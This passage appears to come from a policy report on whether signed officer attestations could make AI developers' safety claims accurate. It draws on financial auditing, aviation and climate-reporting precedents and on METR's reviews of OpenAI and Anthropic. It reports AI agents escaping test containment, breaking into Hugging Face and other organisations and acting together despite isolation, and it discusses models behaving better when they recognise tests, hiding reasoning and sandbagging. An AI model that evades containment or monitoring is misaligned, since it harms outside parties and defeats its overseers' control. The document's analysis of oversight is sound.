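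Neither study tested whether the accounts became more accurate, and both examined the SEC's single order in 2002, not the certification that the Act made permanent. Readers might learn more from an AI officer's signature than investors learned from these, because nobody has yet sorted careful developers from careless ones in the way Haslem describes. But those readers would also be less able than investors to tell when a signature was worthless.

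### What the auditors added

A better test of accuracy is whether managers who reported effective controls really had them. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that 9.3% of audit-exempt companies reporting effective controls had ineffective ones, according to a summary by Free Writings (2018), which puts their sample at 5,302 exempt companies. With an audit, the rate fell to 5.8%. Audits therefore reduced the number of false reports, but would still have missed more than half of them.

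Hidden weaknesses were also expensive, because managers who do not admit a problem tend not to fix it. Ge and colleagues calculated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that unrepaired weaknesses reduced their operating performance by $719 million, nearly twice the savings. Investors were slow to learn of the weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. The two losses can't simply be added together, because the delayed fall was partly a transfer between shareholders, in which people who bought at inflated prices lost what the sellers gained. These are estimates of suspected misreporting, and they depend on how well the researchers could identify weaknesses that companies had not admitted.

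McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, found no such harm from a later exemption for companies with little revenue. They compared changes at the newly exempt companies with changes at companies just above the revenue limit. The exempt companies did not misstate their accounts more often afterwards. They did not report more control weaknesses either, but that is weak reassurance if nobody was checking their reports. Both studies may be right, because a company that has been through several audits of its controls can keep using the procedures it built for them, whereas many of the companies that Ge and colleagues studied had probably never had such an audit.

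McCallen and colleagues also found that the newly exempt companies rarely paid for the audit voluntarily. Their officers still had to certify the accounts, and an outside opinion on the companies' controls might have protected them. These officers could still rely on an ordinary financial audit, so an AI officer with no audit at all might feel more exposed. But the companies' behaviour suggests that requiring a signature will not by itself create much demand for auditors.

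Financial auditors often miss weak controls, even though their profession is mature. The GAO report cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct unreliable accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of these companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had approved the controls at the other 66% and revised their opinions only after the problem became public. AI auditors with a few weeks of access and no agreed standards are unlikely to do better.

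Many managers reported that their own companies' controls were ineffective. For the 2021 financial year, 55.2% of companies' first management reports disclosed ineffective controls, compared with 28.4% of first auditor assessments, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. The companies without auditor assessments were generally smaller and probably had more weaknesses to report. The year was also unusual because many shell companies set up to buy other businesses had to correct their accounts. A fixed rule also gave managers little choice. They cannot call a company's controls effective if it has even one *material weakness*, a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. No comparable rule stops an AI developer from reporting that a model is below a threshold after finding a serious fault in its tests.

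### The exemption grows

The audit of controls may soon cover far fewer companies. In May 2026, the SEC proposed limiting it to companies that have at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and have been filing reports for five years. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall outside the requirement, which together make up only about 6.5% of the market by value, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Final rules on the SEC's main reforms are expected in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

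The case for exempting companies is again about cost. In the GAO's sample, a company's audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost its exemption. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in a comment letter that the proposal goes too far. Congress designed the exemption for newly listed companies to be temporary, Georgiev (2026) wrote, and the proposal would make it the permanent default.

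Exempting small companies makes some sense when the aim is to protect investors, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If the exempt companies make up 6.5% of the market, that limits what their shareholders could lose from weak controls. A developer's size does not limit the harm its AI model could do in the same way. A small developer's model could help someone make a biological weapon as easily as an equally capable model from a large developer. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue.

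### Who signed for the 737 MAX?

Boeing's own employees had helped certify the 737 MAX as safe before two of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese pointed out in *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that, under federal rules, these employees were only lower-level engineers and managers. They could face criminal charges for a false report, but prosecuting them would have done little to change the incentives of the executives above them.

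Blazer and Coglianese proposed that the chief executive of an aircraft manufacturer should certify safety as well as the accounts. In a 2015 filing, Boeing acknowledged that new aircraft such as the 737 MAX brought greater risks of missing its testing and certification schedules, and said that its managers would keep looking for ways to cut costs. Boeing's chief executive had to certify the company's financial reports, but no rule required him to do the same for its safety tests or its system of safety controls.

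Blazer and Coglianese argue that a chief executive can sign an attestation without reviewing hundreds of technical tests, just as she can sign financial statements without reviewing every bookkeeping entry. Her job is to choose capable people and oversee the company's controls, and she can sign for having done that. This argument is convincing for procedural claims, but less so when experts disagree about what the tests mean, as they may about a model's capabilities.

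Some evidence that executive signatures work comes from surveys about Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2006, 68% of auditors surveyed said that executive certification had improved the integrity of financial reporting. One company director said that chief executives now wanted a good audit, where previously there had been a "passing the buck" mentality. These are opinions, not measurements of accuracy, and they describe executives who knew that an auditor would also examine the accounts.

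The proposal identifies a weakness in who was accountable, but it does not establish that delegated checking caused the crashes or that a signature from Boeing's chief executive would have prevented them. Blazer and Coglianese suggest that cost pressure and competition with Airbus may have led Boeing to cut corners by treating the 737 MAX as a version of a design approved in 1967. An engineer can refuse to sign for a test, but she usually cannot change the company's schedule or strategy. An evaluator at an AI developer would be in a similar position if she had to sign for a model her chief executive had already promised to customers.

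### Australia wrote the interim into the law

Australia has introduced climate reporting more deliberately. Companies above certain size thresholds must publish an annual sustainability report under the national standard, AASB S2. The rules began in January 2025 and are being phased in for three groups of companies over three years, according to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces them.

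Directors normally have to declare whether the climate statements themselves comply with the law and the standard. For the first three years, covering financial years that begin between January 2025 and December 2027, section 1707C of the Corporations Act requires a weaker declaration, as BDO's *ASIC provides guidance on directors’ duties in relation to sustainability reporting* explains. Directors have to declare only that, in their opinion, the company has taken *reasonable steps* to ensure that the report complies. A director can honestly sign this even if the report turns out to contain mistakes, provided that the company made a proper effort to avoid them.

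Even under the weaker wording, ASIC expects directors to set up controls and record-keeping, according to Clifford Chance's *Insights from ASIC sustainability reporting guide* (2025). It also expects them to question the methods, inputs and assumptions behind the figures and to decide whether they need more information. An officer at an AI company could do nearly all of this for a safety evaluation today. She could ask how the testers chose their tasks and what they assumed about elicitation, even though there is no agreement yet on the right answers.

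During the transition, Australia also allows only ASIC or a criminal prosecutor to take action over certain "protected statements", so investors cannot bring civil claims that these statements are misleading. Without this protection, investors could use section 769C to challenge a climate forecast that lacked reasonable grounds. BDO's *ASIC provides guidance on the modified liability settings for mandatory sustainability reporting* describes the aim as giving companies, directors and auditors time to gain experience. The protection extends to the auditor's report, which may make auditors more willing to take on unfamiliar work.

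The protection depends on where a company makes the statement. MinterEllison's *Sustainability Reporting* calls it surprising that a sentence can be protected in a sustainability report but not in an investor presentation. Hamilton Locke's *ASIC Regulatory Guide 280* adds that the protection doesn't cover the directors' report either. This may be awkward for companies, but it gives them a reason to keep tentative claims in the formal report, next to the assumptions behind them. A similar rule for AI developers would protect a cautious finding in a system card but not a bolder version of it in a launch announcement.

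Auditors had a plan from the beginning. The national standard-setter issued assurance standards for these reports and a timetable on 28 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *Unpacking Australian sustainability reporting*. So Australia has an end date, which the American software form never had and CMMC has lost. But the guide already mentions a proposal to extend the liability protection. It is too early to say whether the reports are accurate, since the first financial years under the rules ended only in December 2025.

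### What helped make statements accurate?

Fixed criteria, a later check by an outsider, and a real penalty could plausibly make a company's statement about itself more accurate. The cases differ in how much of each they had and in the evidence on how accurate the statements proved to be.

| Statement | Fixed criteria | Later outside check | Penalty | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors' security scores | A list of controls and a scoring scale | On hold since July 2026 | Settlements of $4.6 million and $13 million | One score wrong by 246 points; no overall error rate |
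| Software suppliers' forms | NIST's guidance on secure development | Left to each agency since January 2026 | Federal law on false statements | No figures in the memo that ended the requirement |
| Managers' reports on financial controls | One material weakness rules out a good report | Larger companies only, since 2004 | Fines and prison for knowingly false certification | An estimated 9.3% of good reports false without an audit, 5.8% with one |
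| Australian climate reports | A national reporting standard | Standards and a timetable since January 2025 | Regulator or criminal action only, for protected statements | Too early to judge |
| AI developers' reports under SB 53 | None agreed | None required | Up to $1 million, for large developers | Outsiders have checked little |

The evidence is best for the outside check, because Ge and colleagues could compare companies with and without one. However, their study provides only one set of estimates, about one kind of statement, and McCallen and colleagues found no decline after a different group of companies lost the check. MORSECORP's case is consistent with Ge's results, since its low score emerged when an outside consultant applied the list. For AI, neither California's law nor the White House Accord makes such a check enforceable.

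Fixed criteria do not guarantee accuracy, since MORSECORP had a detailed list and still reported 104, but they made its error provable. If NIST had published only a general instruction to keep data secure, 104 and −142 would have been two opinions, and the company could have defended its own. AI developers are in roughly that position with capability claims. The time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and no standard specified which one an officer should report.

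The evidence that penalties improve accuracy is weaker. The False Claims Act already applied to MORSECORP when it submitted its score, yet when a consultant reported a lower score, the company didn't correct its own until it received a subpoena. This suggests that how likely a company thinks it is to get caught matters at least as much as the size of the fine, although one case cannot prove it. The fine for an AI developer would also be small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than a quarter of what MORSECORP paid, and less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

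These gaps are more serious for some safety claims than for others. For a procedural claim, such as the number of trials on the released version, a legislature could provide the missing check and a larger penalty without waiting for better science. Even with both, a claim that the model is below CB-2 would still lack agreed criteria.

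## How accurate have AI developers' own safety statements been?

Outsiders have checked so few of AI developers' safety statements that nobody can calculate an error rate. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims that a risk was low, it usually agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument for it had weak points. Developers' assumptions about containment have been less accurate. In July 2026 it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. Some developers publish too little for anyone to check, and others have set themselves rules so loose that they could hardly break them.

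### What developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal without waiting for better science. The review also found that most companies had no dedicated risk executive. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors, so an officer at one of them might have no colleague outside the safety team to check a result before signing an attestation.

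These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. The reviewers admit that scoring involves judgment, but they published their reasons for all 780 scores so readers can dispute particular ones.

A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so a clean record of compliance may only mean that the rules were loose. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. An officer could truthfully attest that her company had followed such a framework almost regardless of what it had done.

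The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers what companies do. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
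| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, and its panellists chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinions more than measurements. But its finding that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework is a matter of fact, and it means these companies could not be judged on whether they followed one.

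Companies can also change their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold. An officer could truthfully sign "we followed our framework" before and after such a change, even though her company had promised less the second time. She would therefore need to specify which version of the framework she meant.

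### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

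OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

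The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disputed that the framework was ambiguous.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive measure of autonomy, but it treated that ability as absent. The substitute tests for autonomy may have given a clear enough result to justify this, but an officer should still have asked why doubt led to more safeguards only for cybersecurity.

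On the day before release, she could reasonably have signed a statement explaining how OpenAI interpreted the clause and which tests it had used to judge autonomy. Signing only "we have complied with our framework" would have been much riskier. OpenAI used its safety report to clarify the clause, which suggests that somebody there already knew readers might understand it differently. The safest course was to amend the framework first, as the Midas Project argued OpenAI should have done.

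Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework, so any finding would be hard to predict.

### Answers in place of access

In 2025, METR tried something close to attestation when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about things METR could not observe. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

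Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that OpenAI had also given METR more access than for earlier models, according to METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. But the public never saw the checklist's exact questions. Sato, replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions.

METR published more detail in November 2025, when it used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI coding model. It summarised OpenAI's assurances and said it was assuming they were true without having verified them. It had other evidence that was at least relevant to some of them.

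| OpenAI's assurance | Related evidence that METR had |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | Its results were in line with other benchmark scores |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | It found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning, but called its evidence weak |
| The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in training | A time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was on trend |
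| METR had received any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's own coding software seemed to do worse than METR's |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Benchmark scores that OpenAI had chosen to share |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work | None reported |

Most of these assurances are about procedure. A manager at OpenAI could have checked what the model's training rewarded by asking the people who designed it, whereas METR would have needed access to training records. A signature could add most to assurances of this kind, because the company holds the facts and they are fairly definite. The assurance about contradictory evidence is harder to give, since an officer would have to ask widely before saying that nobody at the company knew of any.

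A developer can give an honest assurance that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI, for example, might sincerely tell an evaluator that it knows of no way to drastically improve a model's score, and then find one. Something like this happened in 2026, when the company discovered that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on a set of puzzle games.

OpenAI's assurances also lacked some features of an attestation. METR's table attributes them to the company, without naming an officer, and mentions no penalty for a false answer. But METR wrote the questions to cover the particular ways its tests could give misleading results. A legislature would have trouble writing questions that good, and more trouble keeping them up to date.

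METR used the method again when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI updated its answers to a later version of the questionnaire. METR concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is one of the few times an outside evaluator has tested a model and backed such a finding, though METR relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

### Right conclusions with weak support

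METR has also reviewed Anthropic's *risk reports*, in which the company argues for a stated level of risk from its models. METR (2025) began with Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and METR's methods would not have stopped a developer from gaming the review.

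The 2026 reviews follow a pattern:

| Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Yes | Several steps in the argument were weak, and the model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research is very low | Yes | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
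| The catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 | Yes | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

For the first of these reviews, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions about it, according to METR (2026). METR noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed with the conclusion, but METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

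The second review was harsher. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

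Both reviews therefore relied on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. An officer signing the day before release could not have cited weeks of uneventful public use. Her statement that the risk was very low might have been true, but on METR's account of the survey, she would have had poor grounds for the part about automated research. Under the FTC's approach to advertising, the model's later good behaviour would not have made up for this. She could reasonably have signed a narrower statement that gave the survey results accurately, including how few people had answered.

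She could also have caught the miscounted answer by asking to see the responses. Anthropic planned to correct its report. METR took the planned changes into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and had no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence. But METR still thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, a gap Anthropic could not fix just by reporting the same survey more carefully.

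Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into separate claims, each with its own degree of confidence. It rates severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed as "very unlikely", and the company's safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Reviewers can challenge these claims one at a time, which makes the report more useful than a single verdict. But it is hard to imagine what, short of a disaster, would prove "somewhat likely" wrong, and even a disaster might not be enough to prove it.

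### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The August report also contained a claim that METR could compare with numbers. Anthropic has set a threshold for the point at which AI speeds up its research so much that it makes two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August it said that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

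From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included test scores for every model Anthropic had built, three of which were better than anything the public had seen. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

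An estimate for October does not establish what was true in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it only plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, said in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed it.

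The result also depends on whether the whole speed-up counts or only the part due to AI. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold for the whole speed-up, but counting only the 80% of the extra pace due to AI gives a rate of about 1.8, slightly below it. With either calculation, METR's range is too wide to show whether the threshold was met, but an officer would still need to know which one her company's threshold required.

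In July she could have signed the claim that catastrophic risk was low, and METR would later have agreed with her. She would have had much more trouble signing an unqualified statement that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic had its own test scores, so she could have asked for a chart of progress over time that included the unreleased models. With an estimate near the threshold and a range that extended to both sides of it, she could honestly have written that the company thought its models were below the threshold but could not rule out that they had crossed it.

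Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate of the speedup because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR much as they would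 otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

### Tests that reached the outside world

A developer testing how well its models can hack normally has to assume the models will attack only the targets it gives them. This assumption was wrong at two companies in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI's set-up was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured.

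No law had required either company to attest that its tests were contained, so these incidents did not expose a false attestation. They do show how reliable one might have been if an officer at each company had been asked, the day before, to attest that "our cyber evaluations cannot affect outside systems."

At Anthropic, the sentence would have been false because of how the company had set up the tests. An officer can have someone check this kind of procedural claim by comparing the actual configuration with the intended one and trying to reach an outside address from inside the test. If she had ordered such a check and it had found nothing, she would have had reasonable grounds for the sentence, even if the check had missed an unusual fault. Relying on the test plan alone would not have been enough.

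The OpenAI case is harder because a claim that agents can't escape a test environment depends on the agents as well as the environment. A barrier that contains a weak model may not contain a strong one. To support the claim, OpenAI would have needed to let an attacker at least as skilled as its agents try to escape. Without such a trial, an officer could have attested only that engineers had checked the barriers on a certain date, by certain methods, and that she knew of no escape so far. That statement would have been useful, but it would have given people at Hugging Face little reason for reassurance.

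The incident also raised doubts about how OpenAI had classified the models involved. Its framework requires safeguards before development continues on a model that reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to him to have met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought so too on a plain reading of the framework. Both were judging from outside the company, and OpenAI's later decision to place GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level does not establish where the July models belonged. But while tests of those models' hacking ability were still running, an officer could not reasonably have signed a statement that they were below Critical, and should have written that the company had not yet determined their level.

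Both incidents happened during testing. Transparency reports under California's law and the FRONTIER Act are due when a developer releases a model, so an officer who signed only those reports would not have had to address containment beforehand. METR (2026) similarly argues that, for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

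### How little outsiders have tested

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023. Developers took part in twelve, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Only two reports date from 2026, one on GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic alone released at least six models that year. Other organisations, such as Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models before release.

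Reviews of a developer's own argument are rarer still. METR has published five reviews of risk reports since October 2025, all on Anthropic's reports, and they vary in depth. METR had extensive non-public data for its November review of automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication but redacted nothing.

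METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over one month. These companies, or their AI divisions, took the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index. Companies can decline to take part in such assessments, and the ones with the most to hide are the likeliest to have reason to. The statements that outsiders have checked are therefore probably more accurate than those they haven't.

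## How would a false attestation be found and punished?

Without an auditor, a false attestation would probably be discovered through an employee's report, an accident, an outsider's test of the model, or a comparison with the company's other records. All of these are better at exposing false claims about how a company ran its tests than false claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. California's fine for a false statement would be trivial for a large developer, but European fines and ordinary consumer law could cost it far more. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have penalised a developer for a false statement about a safety evaluation.

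### What can employees report?

Employees see test records that outsiders do not, and California's SB 53 protects those who report to the authorities a suspected false statement about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the first time employees have been able to correct what companies say about their safety frameworks.

The law gives less protection to an employee who sees a danger but no false statement. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has passed the CB-2 threshold, but her managers have looked carefully at the same evidence and disagree. Their published finding may be lawful even if it is wrong. She can still report the danger, but only if she is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff probably qualify, according to the Institute, but a court could limit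 the group to those who work on catastrophic risks. The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and catastrophic in scale, with the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion. Few employees could be sure a risk met that test before they reported it.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send whoever made a report monthly updates, and inform the board every quarter. But the law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify that person, and few people may know enough about a given test to have written the report.

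The Institute for Law & AI identifies several other gaps:

- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.
- Outside evaluators have none either, whether they make a report or help a government investigation.
- The law does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the public, even in an emergency.
- The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000.

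An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages, and the employer then bears much of the burden of proof. The threat of such a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than the fine. But the employee would have to risk her career first, and SB 53 offers no reward like the $851,000 that MORSECORP's head of security received.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

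Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She says she once needed that access for her work and could not get the company to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders repeated that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was.

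According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI began looking for a source after a news site published a story in September about the design of its Astra model. Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. They asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, a messaging app, and found that some messages were set to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the news site, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

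The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot disclose, and it has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret. But the dispute exposes a gap in SB 53, which protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. If an evaluator instead told METR that her employer had overstated a result, SB 53 would probably not protect her, even though METR might be the outsider best able to understand her concern.

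Korbak believes he was really dismissed for warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The law might protect such internal warnings, but he would have to show that they concerned a legal violation or a sufficiently large danger.

Clear rules would help employees and evaluators more than general assurances that staff may speak freely. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers' letter, which asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has already done some of this, according to the Hindustan Times, by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. Such a rule gives employees a better idea of which conversations could get them fired.

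### Accidents and outside tests

An accident can expose a false claim that nobody inside the company has reported. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its agents under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, the company spent weeks missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

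Developers do not have to report every such event. SB 53 requires reports only of *critical safety incidents*, and it defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this causes injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and somebody is injured or killed.
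4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so it would fit best under the fourth. Many of the other 80 or more incidents may not have qualified. Even when a developer files a report, the public may never see it.

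Accidents are also a poor way to discover that a capability claim was false. If an officer wrongly attests that a model cannot help design a new weapon, people might not discover the error until someone uses such a weapon in an attack.

Government testers and outside researchers could find the error sooner, although after release they may have to get past the safeguards on the public version. Even if they found the error, the officer could still have had reasonable grounds for her claim when she signed.

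To judge that, an investigator needs the company's internal records. California's experience suggests that a subpoena may not produce them quickly. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI responded mostly with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

Investigators can often learn something by comparing what a company has told different audiences, without running new tests. Pao and colleagues illustrate this with *Shamoon v. GM*, a lawsuit about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. That December, investors sued both companies and several executives, alleging that the defendants had misled them about the technology and the accident.

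Cruise's executives had said that its cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that the two phrases meant the same thing, but in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan disagreed. It held that investors could sue over "Level 4" because SAE, an engineering body, had defined the term in its classification of automated driving, which gave the court a benchmark to compare with the cars' actual abilities. Investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

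After the accident, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. It also had a legal duty to tell regulators what had happened, and the full story became public after California suspended its permit. The court also found that the two accounts differed enough to support the investors' allegations that Cruise's public statements were false and that the company had acted with *scienter*, meaning that it knew they were false or was reckless about it. It decided only which claims could go forward, not whether Cruise had committed fraud.

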